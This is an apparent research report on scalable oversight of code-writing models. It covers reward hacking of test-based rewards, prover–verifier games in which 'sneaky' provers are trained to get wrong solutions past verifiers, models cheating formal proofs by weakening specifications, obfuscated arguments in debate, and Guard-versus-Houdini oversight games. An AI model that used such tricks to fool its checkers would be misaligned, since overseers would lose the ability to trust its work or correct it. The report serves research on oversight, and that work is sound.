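In the Qwen Team's experiments, some checks failed and repairs helped. The test reward stopped tracking clean solutions, and the monitor largely corrected this. The first web-page judge rewarded long code, and the interactive judge avoided that problem. The evaluator for whole projects isn't an example of a check that failed as the code writer improved, because the researchers were improving a check that was already poor.

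The claim that every fixed check will eventually fail goes much further. Zhao and colleagues cite a mathematical result that almost any imperfect stand-in for a goal can be exploited in principle. But a possible exploit matters only if training finds it, and a good enough check might last as long as a company needs it. The Qwen Team's diagram of a model and its checks repeatedly overtaking each other illustrates the theory and doesn't plot measurements from several rounds of failure and repair.

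The monitoring experiment doesn't establish that the monitor needs continual updates, either. The researchers updated it throughout training but don't report how a monitor with a fixed list would have done. A direct test would be to freeze one copy of the monitor early in training, keep updating another, and have people who use neither monitor judge the resulting solutions. Repeating this with stronger models would show whether the frozen copy fails sooner.

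Continual repair also depends on spotting new shortcuts before they become common. The Qwen Team relies on another model for this, and such models miss many cases. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark of 517 agent records on which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the reward hacking. If the reviewing model consistently overlooked a shortcut, it would never be added to the monitor's list, however often the researchers updated it.

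## Prover–verifier games: training a model to be checkable

The Qwen Team tried to keep its checks ahead of the model by repairing them. Developers could instead train the code writer to produce work that a weaker model or a person can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). The stronger model, called the prover, writes solutions, and the weaker model, called the verifier, judges them.

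OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes training a model from the GPT-4 family with a reward only for reaching the right final answer. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and often worked the same problem in several ways. Late in training, they were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. People with 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from less heavily trained models. The two-test reward that Wen and colleagues used for code was shallow, whereas this reward was almost always accurate. Legibility still suffered because the reward ignored everything except the answer.

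### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues call a prover checkable if it and its verifier meet two conditions, which they adapt from the theory of interactive proofs:

- **Completeness:** for every problem, the helpful prover writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover trained to fool it.

In symbols, x is a problem and h(x) is the helpful prover's solution to it. For any solution z, c(x, z) is 1 if z is correct and 0 if it isn't. The verifier's score, v(x, z), ranges from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept).

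completeness: for every x, c(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1

soundness: for every x and every prover s, if c(x, s(x)) = 0 then v(x, s(x)) = 0

Here s can be any prover of the same kind as the helpful one, so the verifier only has to withstand models like the one whose answers people want to use.

Soundness means perfect recall against a writer that is trying to get errors through. Completeness requires that the helpful prover is never wrong and that its solutions raise no false alarms. Real models don't fully meet either condition, so the researchers looked for high accuracy, few false alarms and resistance to a limited set of attacks.

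### A round of training

The researchers enlarged a standard set of word problems with 100,000 synthetic ones and gave the prover and verifier separate halves. Each round then went as follows:

1. Collect equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the untrained prover and, after the first round, from the provers of earlier rounds. Train the small verifier to score the correct ones higher.
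2. Prompt the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", with equal probability. Use reinforcement learning to reward convincing correct solutions in the helpful role and convincing incorrect ones in the sneaky role.
3. Add the new solutions from both roles to the verifier's training data. Return both models to their starting weights and begin the next round.

An error that fools the verifier in one round therefore becomes a training example in the next. In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna was 9, then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. By round 3, it was multiplying Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, then doing the remaining arithmetic correctly to get 75. Zhou and colleagues saw the same kind of consistent error in strong models that had not been told to mislead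 anyone.

The theory requires a reward r(v, q) with two properties, where v is the verifier's score and q is 1 if the solution fits the prover's role and 0 if it doesn't:

- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any two scores, so a solution that fits the role always earns more than one that doesn't;
- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂, so among solutions that fit the role, the more convincing one earns more.

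The reward that worked best breaks the rule that fitting the role always earns a higher reward. It compares each solution's score with the average for several attempts at the same problem. If a solution scores above average, the difference is added as a reward when the solution fits the role and subtracted as a penalty when it doesn't. Any other solution gets −1. In the helpful role, a wrong solution that scores 0.5 above average therefore gets −0.5, which is better than the −1 for a correct solution that doesn't score above average.

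A reward closer to the theory worked less well. The researchers suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style without checking the mathematics. In support of this, a very small classifier could tell the two kinds of solution apart throughout training with this reward. With the better-performing reward, it could do so in early rounds but was close to guessing by the last.

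### What Theorem 1 guarantees

The paper's Theorem 1 concerns a game in which the verifier commits to a strategy first, knowing that the prover will then choose its best response. A stable outcome of this game is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. By the theorem, completeness and soundness hold at an equilibrium, and an equilibrium exists wherever they hold.

The argument is that the game cannot be at equilibrium if the verifier or the helpful prover fails, because a prover could then earn more reward by changing its solution. If the verifier gave some wrong solution a score above zero, the sneaky prover could switch to that solution. If the helpful prover gave a wrong answer, it could switch to a correct one.

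The theorem assumes that the prover can be any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions. Language models can represent only some of these rules, and they choose their words partly at random. Training may also fail to reach an equilibrium. The proof assumes that a verifier can judge the solutions without error, but doesn't show that a small model could. And because the best reward breaks one of the theorem's conditions, the theorem gives a reason to try the game but doesn't guarantee anything about the models it produced.

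The link between equilibrium and reliable checking can also fail in theory. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studies an earlier version of the game in which the prover sends a single message. Under looser assumptions, it finds a case where a reliable verifier exists but reaching an equilibrium doesn't guarantee one. The paper proposes letting the verifier ask follow-up questions and judging it by its worst errors instead of its average error. In principle, a verifier that can ask questions can check a much larger class of problems than one that only reads a finished proof.

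### How much weaker can the verifier be?

Kirchner and colleagues tried verifiers of different sizes, measured by pre-training compute:

| Verifier's compute as a share of the prover's | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility |
| About 1/1,000 to 1/60 | The helpful prover improved, and the sneaky prover needed longer each round to find convincing errors |
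| Equal | The prover became accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not become harder to fool |

The matched verifier did badly, although a matched critic usually has the best chance of keeping pace. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself. They also accept that different training settings might have helped the largest and smallest verifiers, since they tuned an important setting only for the ratio of 1/1,000.

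These results suggest that a company could run into trouble if it keeps the same verifier as its prover grows. A tenfold increase in the prover's compute would turn a verifier-to-prover ratio of 1/1,000 into 1/10,000, the ratio at which training failed. But the researchers varied only the verifier, and a ratio that fails with one pair of models might work with a more capable pair. Nobody has yet tested this directly by training a series of stronger provers against a fixed verifier.

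Within the workable range, verifiers became harder to fool. The researchers trained new sneaky provers against them using three rewards. After the initial round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood all three attacks for 8,000 training steps. A verifier with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of them until round 4.

In another experiment, the prover had no assigned role and earned reward only for convincing the verifier, much as in ordinary RLHF. In each round, the researchers trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were right, then retrained the verifier on the prover's solutions. After each retraining, the prover's accuracy usually took longer to fall this far than it had in the round before, although the problems were easy and had known answers. The Qwen Team's diagram of checks failing and recovering was not based on measurements like these.

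Newer models have done well in a simpler test of soundness. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the correct answers to 198 difficult science questions and had to defend wrong ones. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted only 6% of the wrong answers, or 9% when Sonnet knew it was arguing with a smaller model. Sonnet defended only wrong answers, so the test doesn't measure how often Haiku would reject a correct one. Sonnet was also only following instructions, whereas OpenAI's sneaky provers had trained against the verifier they were trying to fool.

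### What people could check

In the main human study, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements. They had 45 seconds for each solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. Over the rounds, they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they were about as accurate on these solutions as on those from the starting model, although the prover had become much better at mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues plot these results but do not state the percentages for each round.

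This is encouraging because the training used the small verifier in place of human judgements, and what helped the verifier also seems to have helped people, at least when they were in a hurry. The study doesn't show how much the training would help someone with ten minutes and a calculator.

The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. People judged them less accurately as the rounds went on, but this comes from a pilot study in which ten contractors had a minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice may have hidden some of the decline, or tiredness may have caused some of it. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed. In the pilot, training the prover only to convince the verifier did not significantly change people's accuracy.

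Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky prover to produce errors for training critics. This could supply the model-made bugs that McAleese and colleagues wanted. But the helpful and sneaky provers are the same model given different prompts, so a company that trained its code writer this way would also teach it to write convincing errors.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover reached 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness (Kim and Lee, 2026, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*). OpenAI says the method kept half of the improvement from training for correctness alone. This loss of accuracy from making a model's work easier to check is an example of a legibility tax.

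Part of the tax may arise because the prover has to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested dividing these jobs between two models, and Kim and Lee did so. They first trained a solver, based on Llama-2-7B, solely to get the right answer. They then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier could check them. The game rewarded a faithful translator for keeping the solver's answer and a sneaky one for arguing for a wrong answer.

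Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness so that the verifier must accept the prover's correct solutions, but the prover may sometimes be wrong. They require the translator to be faithful to the solver but don't require it to be correct.

On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, and the solver and translator together were right 56.9% of the time. A single prover that had to be both correct and convincing was right only 22.3% of the time. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which could be another main cause of its low score.

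The translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of the problems, so accuracy unsurprisingly didn't fall. No human study tested whether people can check the translations more easily, which is what matters. Kim and Lee report only that the translations generally became shorter and more structured.

The translator also had to rewrite the 43% of solutions that were wrong. The reward discourages it from making these too convincing, but any translation that scores no higher than the average of four attempts gets a penalty of 2. A translation that scores above average always loses less than that, even when the answer is wrong. The reward therefore gives the translator little incentive to let a wrong solution look doubtful, and a tidy explanation could make that solution more persuasive to a person.

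### From word problems to programs

To illustrate the danger of illegible work, Kirchner and colleagues describe a sorting routine that a highly capable model might write, fast and compact but almost impossible to follow. However, they ran no experiments on code, and nobody appears to have published a version of their game in which models write programs and people judge them.

The biggest obstacle is that training needs known answers. Software can check a word problem by comparing the final number with the right one, but the closest equivalent for a program is a set of tests, which may miss errors. If a wrong program passes, the training treats it as correct, so the helpful prover earns a reward for making it convincing and the verifier learns to accept it.

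Hammond and Adam-Day used a related game to check existing programs. They took solutions to APPS programming problems and had GPT-4o-mini insert subtle bugs into half of them, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o, as the prover, then exchanged messages with GPT-4o-mini, as the verifier, about whether each program met its specification. After eight rounds of training, the best versions of the game improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone.

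Part of this advantage came from a training flaw that made the lone verifier too reluctant to accept programs. Correcting this raised the verifier's average accuracy considerably. The prover also could only argue about the code, not change it, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can learn to write programs that are easier to check.

### Splitting a program into parts

Another way to make a program checkable is to rewrite it as a set of smaller functions, each with a clear purpose. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, had GPT-4 do this with its own solutions to contest problems. They compared both versions' outputs on test cases to check that the split had not changed what the program did.

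The researchers measured how much a split helped by watching programmers repair the program:

assistive value = ∫₀ᵀ (share of tests passed at time t) dt

This is the area under a graph of test results against repair time, where T is the total time allowed. Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests until someone fixes it completely. If the fix takes 20 minutes of a one-hour session, the value is 0.4 × 20 + 1 × 40 = 48. If it takes 50 minutes, the value is 0.4 × 50 + 1 × 10 = 30. GPT-4 received five pairs of better and worse splits, with the programmers' comments, and used them to criticise, revise and rank new splits.

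Thirty programmers tried to repair 30 faulty programs. Non-experts fully repaired 30.0% of the original programs and 63.3% of the split versions. For experts, the share rose from 56.7% to 90.0%. With the split versions, non-experts took 12 minutes instead of 40 to reach an average of 68% of tests passed. Most of the benefit came on hard problems.

Every program in the test was wrong, and the programmers had to repair it. The experiment therefore can't show whether splitting programs helps people decide which ones to accept, or whether it makes them more likely to find fault with correct code. The researchers also didn't test splitting on subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

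When the weaker GPT-3.5 judged whether GPT-4's APPS programs were correct, splitting the programs raised its accuracy from 6.1% to 22.4%. Tossing a coin would get about 50% of these verdicts right, so such a judge would still be less accurate than guessing.

Asking GPT-4 to write its programs in split form from the start may have made them slightly worse. It solved 16.7% of 120 problems that way and 18.3% when it wrote normally, a difference of only two problems. Its programs also passed fewer tests on average, 37.4% instead of 41.5%. This could be a small legibility tax on code. Rewriting a finished program avoids the tax, much as Kim and Lee's translator does, but a translator for programs has to preserve behaviour on every input, not just one final answer.

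Developers who want to reward checkable code also need a way to measure it. When people compared two ways of splitting a program without repairing it, they picked the more helpful one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, while GPT-4 picked it 78.1% of the time after seeing the examples. Automated readability scores can also be badly wrong. *Back to the Future* (2026) describes a piece of code that all five developers gave the lowest possible rating, while four established readability models placed it between the 74th and 92nd percentiles. Testing whether judges reach the right verdict would be slower, but the results would be much harder to misinterpret.

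### Clear code that leaves something out

A program can be easy to read and still omit a requirement. Leaving out a condition in a word problem usually changes the final number, but a program with an omission may go wrong only on certain inputs, as with the Django patch that accepted the number 1. Every line in the program may be correct, so the judge has to compare it with the request, item by item, to notice what is missing.

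Good structure sometimes helps people notice missing code. In one contest problem, Wen and colleagues found that the split version put two special cases into functions called "check_zero_piles" and "check_same_piles", and people quickly realised that a third was missing. This works when the missing piece belongs to a visible group. If a program never checks who is allowed to delete a file, tidy functions for deleting files won't help anyone notice the omission.

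A prover–verifier game on code could make this problem better or worse. A sneaky code writer would have an incentive to omit requirements, since the remaining code could look flawless. Retraining the verifier on those programs could teach it to check for missing requirements, but only where the tests revealed the omission.

Developers can require a mathematical proof instead of relying on the judgment of a small language model, which a confident explanation can sway. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs along with proofs that software can check. The software certifies a program only if it meets its specification, a formal list of what the program must guarantee, for every possible input.

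A model can still cheat by changing what it has to prove. It might weaken a guarantee, exclude difficult inputs, or tell the software to assume what the model was supposed to prove. Ma and colleagues therefore compare the submitted specification with the original and look for unproved assumptions. A complete proof without cheating scores between 2 and 3, and a partial one scores between 0 and 1. A program that passes only because the model altered the specification scores between −1 and 0, and one that relies on a forbidden assumption scores −2 or less.

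These precautions can't supply a requirement that the specification never contained. One of the paper's examples is a function that searches a list for a number and returns its position, or the length of the list if the number isn't there. The specification has three parts:

- the result lies between 0 and the length of the list;
- if the result is less than the length, the number is at that position;
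- the number doesn't appear anywhere before that position.

Without the last part of the specification, a function could always return the length of the list and still be provably correct. It would be one line long and easy to read, but it would never find anything.

Someone therefore still has to check the specification, which can be long. In the tasks that Ma and colleagues built from real issues in Python projects, the median specification is 117 lines. After training, their 35-billion-parameter model wrote a verified program for every held-out task in this set, compared with 56.3% before. But each program was a separate model of the behaviour the issue required, not the patch that would go into the project.

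When the model also had to write the patch, it produced a fully verified program for up to 88.1% of the issues, but at most 72.5% of its patches passed the project's hidden tests, up from 59.6% before training. A second model helped write proofs in that run. In a run without the second model, the share of verified programs rose from 84.4% to 89.9%, but the share of patches that passed the tests did not reliably improve.

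## Debate, and oversight measured across a capability gap

When a critic faults a program, the judge has to decide whether to believe the complaint. In a debate, the code writer can answer, the critic can reply, and the judge decides only after hearing both. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a method of scalable oversight. Two models take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

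### A debate about one small function

Suppose, as an invented example, that someone asks for a function that returns the second-highest score in a list, counting tied scores once. The code writer's function sorts the scores from highest to lowest and returns the second entry. A debate about it might go like this:

1. The writer claims that the function is correct.
2. The critic names a failing input. For the scores 90, 90 and 80, the function returns 90 but should return 80.
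3. The writer agrees that the function returns 90 but disputes the expected output. Two players scored 90, so the writer argues that 90 is also the second-highest score.
4. The judge rereads the request, finds the words "counting tied scores once", and decides for the critic.

The debate reduced a question about every possible list to one about four words in the request, so the judge didn't have to read the code or search for a failing input.

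Here the critic's first comment would have been enough, because the judge could have run the function on those three scores and compared the result with the request, whatever the writer replied. Critique assistance is in effect a debate that stops after one critique, and it works when the judge can check the critic's counterexample.

Debate fails when the judge can't check the critic's claim. Suppose a function counts the prime numbers up to a given limit, and the critic claims that its answer for one trillion is one too high. The judge can run the function but has no trusted answer to compare with the result. A critic could make the same claim about a correct function, and the judge couldn't tell which claim was true.

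Irving and colleagues use prime counting to show how further rounds help. The writer claims a total number of primes in a range, then has to state how many lie in the lower half, which also fixes the number in the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the critic says which. The writer then splits that half, and so on until a single number is left. For the primes up to one trillion, this takes about 40 splits. The judge does some addition and subtraction along the way, then checks whether that one number is prime. If the writer's total was right, the critic ends up disputing a true statement and loses.

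The debate should continue until one side gives up, even if the judge feels sure earlier. In another example from Irving and colleagues, Bali seems a better holiday than Alaska until one side points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Alaska then seems better, until the other side mentions a faster passport service.

### What a limited judge can decide

To describe how much debate could add, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. The debaters have unlimited computing power. In the formulas below, q is the question, ∃x means "there is a statement x", and ∀y means "for every statement y".

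| What the judge has to go on | Formula | Problems the judge can decide |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | H(q) | P: problems the judge can solve unaided |
| A proposed solution | ∃x H(q, x) | NP: problems whose solutions the judge can check |
| A solution and one critique | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P: problems where a right solution survives every critique |
| Many alternating statements | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE: problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |

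Saunders and colleagues apply the same analogy to critiques in an appendix to their 2022 paper. Ordinary RLHF, in which people look for flaws unaided, corresponds to NP. If people only have to recognise a valid critique, supervision moves up to Σ₂P, where the typical problem is to decide whether any answer has no recognisable critique. Adding a model that criticises critiques would raise supervision another level.

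Debate reaches a fixed level of this hierarchy with a fixed number of statements, and reaches PSPACE if that number can grow with the size of the question. By the paper's Theorem 1, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for whom a debate between perfect players gives the right answer. This is because any such problem can be written as a formula of alternating "there is" and "for every" choices. The debaters make those choices in turn, and whichever side is right always has a winning reply. As with P and NP, most computer scientists believe that each row of the table covers more problems than the one before.

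The argument appeals to anyone worried about whether critics can keep pace, because the judge's ability stays fixed and all the extra power comes from the debaters. A novice at the board game Go can't evaluate a professional's moves, but can count the score at the end of a game between two professionals, and the result is evidence about which of them played better.

That depends on strong assumptions. Both sides must play optimally, so the truthful side always finds the best reply, however much computation it takes. They must also oppose each other, since two cooperating models could agree on a false answer. And they need facts that neither can fake. In a debate about code, running the program can supply many of these.

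The judge must also be right about the final step. A judge who misread "counting tied scores once" would decide for the writer, however well the critic had argued. Training a debater to win also rewards it for steering towards the points that judges get wrong, so even a rare kind of mistake could decide many debates.

Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as only analogies. Their practical case depends on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say needs testing in each setting. Their only experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two agents took turns revealing pixels to a classifier that could see only six of them, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

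### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate, the critic can always tell which half of the range contains the error. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often make this impossible. They had been running debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges, and had already changed the rules to stop several simpler tricks. For example, they introduced cross-examination to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous wording. The organisers save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. In the debate about scores, this would make it harder for the writer to switch between two meanings of "second-highest".

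They found no such fix for what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments where a few steps contain a fatal error and neither side knows which. The honest side knows that the conclusion is false but can't point to the mistake.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that is known to be composite but that nobody has factored. The honest debater says that it has smaller prime factors, because a reliable test shows that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it, so there are none. One of these statements must be false, but the honest debater can't say which, because anyone who could reliably do so could find the factors by repeatedly narrowing the range. The honest debater can only reply that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same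 about the proof that the test works.

The judge then sees two long arguments, and each debater insists that the other's contains an error. Every step the judge examines in the honest argument is right, and so is nearly every step in the dishonest one. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, checking ten at random finds it only 1% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool anyone, because the honest side could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. But they believe they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. The dishonest debater keeps adding plausible claims, each of which would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. Eventually it has enough false claims to support the answer, without knowing which ones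 are false.

Debates about code have some protection, because a critic with a failing input can show that a program is wrong without knowing which line is at fault. They have less protection when the critic has good reasons for doubt but no failing input. Suppose a code writer gives a 1,000-step argument that no user of a system can ever read another user's files. The critic may recognise the design as a kind that usually leaks, but fail to find the leak. It would be right but unable to prove it to the judge, much like the models in OpenAI's 2022 experiment that noticed more flaws than they could usefully describe.

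Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only what that debater could verify itself. This reduces the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, the class where a judge can check a complete written proof in polynomial time with the help of random choices. They add that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of claims they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step. If models are like this too, a stronger writer and critic may know more about a program without being able to show the judge any more about it.

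### Two theoretical replies

In the original theory of debate, the honest side might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side can always succeed with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. The protocols also cover systems that behave partly at random, whereas the original method for debating a simulation worked only for deterministic ones.

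This makes honest debate feasible in principle, but only when the honest side has a step-by-step argument of manageable length and the judge can settle any single step. It doesn't help in the cases that worried Barnes and Christiano, where a critic has only an intuition or its explicit argument would be far too long to work through.

In 2025, the same three researchers proposed prover–estimator debate, which deals with obfuscated arguments more directly. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes this work as an analysis of the conditions under which recursive debates, which split a claim into smaller ones, remain sound despite such arguments. One debater, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability and doesn't have to say which one is false. The prover can challenge a probability it thinks is wrong, and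 the debate then moves to that subclaim.

This helps because the estimator can give a good reason to doubt a claim without finding an error. Suppose a claim depends on 1,000 independent steps and the estimator gives each a 99.9% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is then only about 37%, and the prover can't easily show that 99.9% should have been 100%.

The researchers prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that its argument is stable. An argument is stable, roughly, if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't greatly change the probability of the main claim. An honest debater whose argument has 1,000 fragile steps would therefore face the same difficulty as a dishonest one.

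That is a demanding condition for software, where one wrong comparison can make an access check useless. Developers might meet it by building several independent safeguards into a program, so that the case for safety doesn't depend on every line being correct. For ordinary code, the condition may exclude many of the arguments a judge most needs help with. Neither proof shows that training would lead language models to the winning strategies.

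### Weaker models as judges in 2024

At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, carried out a large early test of debate with weaker judges. The strongest model they used was Gemini Pro 1.5, which is now several generations old, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks and compared three basic designs:

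- in debate, two copies of a model argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge then chose between them;
- in consultancy, one model argued for an answer, right half the time and wrong half the time, and the judge could question it;
- in direct answering, the judge chose an answer without help.

In the reading comprehension tasks, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see. Debate made every judge more accurate than consultancy did. It also beat direct answering for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But judges did even better when they read the article themselves, so at least part of debate's advantage here came from giving them information that the experiment had withheld.

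The only coding task used school mathematics problems. The judge had to choose between two short Python programs, one that printed the right answer and one that printed a wrong one. A judge who could solve the problem didn't need to understand either program, so this was much easier than reviewing a real change to a codebase. Kenton and colleagues ran their significance tests on this task together with four others in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. These covered general knowledge, science, logic and common misconceptions, and the results therefore say little about code in particular:

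| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering on these five tasks |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Less accurate |

Debate beat consultancy on these tasks, but consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases in which a model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. In those cases, judges were much more likely to notice a wrong answer in debate than in consultancy, but slightly less likely to accept a right one. In this report's terms, adding an opponent raised recall but also caused more false alarms.

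Stronger debaters made judges only slightly more accurate. The improvement was clearer in reading comprehension, where judges depended on the debaters for quotations. On the other tasks, stronger debaters made little difference. This is weak evidence that debate benefits from better models. Developers had also already trained these models to be honest, which may have made them poor at defending falsehoods.

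The outcome of a debate depends heavily on the judge's reasoning. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on logic problems in which Gemini Pro 1.5, as judge, had picked the wrong side, and attributed 11 of the errors to the judge's faulty reasoning. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't act on it.

### A newer test on competition code

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a setup much closer to critique assistance on 976 programming-contest problems. One copy of a model wrote a program, and another copy served as a matched critic, which could agree that the program was correct. A weaker model judged the program after two rounds of statements from each side. In the comparison condition, the code writer defended its program without an opponent.

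The study scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 score for identifying correct programs and the F1 score for identifying wrong ones. A judge that approves everything scores badly, even if most programs are correct. The study also examined a sample of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had done its own reasoning instead of summarising what the debaters said.

| Writer and critic | Judge | Problems solved alone (writer, judge) | Effect of debate on macro-F1 | Judge checked for itself, without and with a critic |
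|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

Debate clearly helped only one of the three pairs, and its advantage there fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. The changes for the other two pairs were small enough to be due to chance. The capability gap doesn't explain the difference, because it was nearly the same in the pair that benefited, where the writer solved 8.5 percentage points more problems than the judge, as in the GPT-OSS pair, which didn't benefit and had a gap of 8.7 points.

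Elasky and colleagues think debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct programs from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's complaint as a claim to check. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges did less of their own checking once they had a critic. Debate also helped two pairs of newer models from Google and Anthropic on visual logic puzzles, where both conditions held. Because the two conditions held or failed together in all five pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more.

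The two conditions are a more useful test of whether critics keep pace than the size of the gap between writer and judge. If a better code writer is also a better critic, the judge may benefit as long as it can check what the critic finds. But if the new writer's errors are so subtle that its own critic is no better than the judge at finding them, debate doesn't help.

The models also seemed better at checking programs than at writing them. They solved 60–74% of problems across the code and logic tasks, but judged 76–91% of solutions correctly. This comparison overstates the models' advantage at checking, though. If a model solves 74% of problems, a checker that called every solution correct without reading it would be right 74% of the time.

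Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Where debate helped, removing the later rebuttals left 94–99% of the judges' verdicts unchanged. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round and three. This fits the debate about scores, in which a counterexample that the judge could check made the reply unnecessary. In theory, debate offers the most when the judge can't check the counterexample and the debaters have to break it down over many rounds. This result doesn't test that case, and no experiment on code appears to have done so yet.

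Human judges may use debates differently from models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, still only moderately better than guessing, while consultancy brought no improvement. The starting accuracy was low partly because the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to begin with a mistaken belief about the topic.

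Results for model judges were mixed. When the judges weren't told what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. None of the debates were about code, so they don't show whether a programmer would gain as much as these participants did.

All these experiments prompted existing models to debate, whereas Irving and colleagues wanted to train models through debate. Carro and colleagues cite two training studies from 2026. In one, debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on a model's feedback. In the other, training on a weaker judge's decisions made the debaters better at mathematics, but they also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

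### Rating both sides

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight depends on the capability gap. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Fourteen models played the games, and nearly every model faced nearly every other in both roles.

Each model received two Elo ratings for each game, one for each role. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, predict the chance that one player will beat another:

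chance that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) ÷ 400))

The Guard wins half the time when the two ratings are equal, about 24% of the time when its rating is 200 points lower, and about 9% of the time when its rating is 400 points lower.

The researchers then compared these game ratings with each model's general ability, using its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected the relationship to have three parts. Below some level of ability, a model can't play the game at all, so its rating is flat. Above that level, the rating rises in a straight line, and eventually it levels off because the model already plays as well as anyone can:

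game rating = lowest rating + slope × (general ability − ability at which improvement starts)

This formula applies only to the rising part. The slope shows how much a gain in general ability helps in a particular role. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini start evenly matched, and the Houdini then gains 400 points of general ability. If its slope is 0.5, it gains 200 points in the game, and the Guard's chance of winning falls to 24%. If its slope is zero, the Guard still wins half the time.

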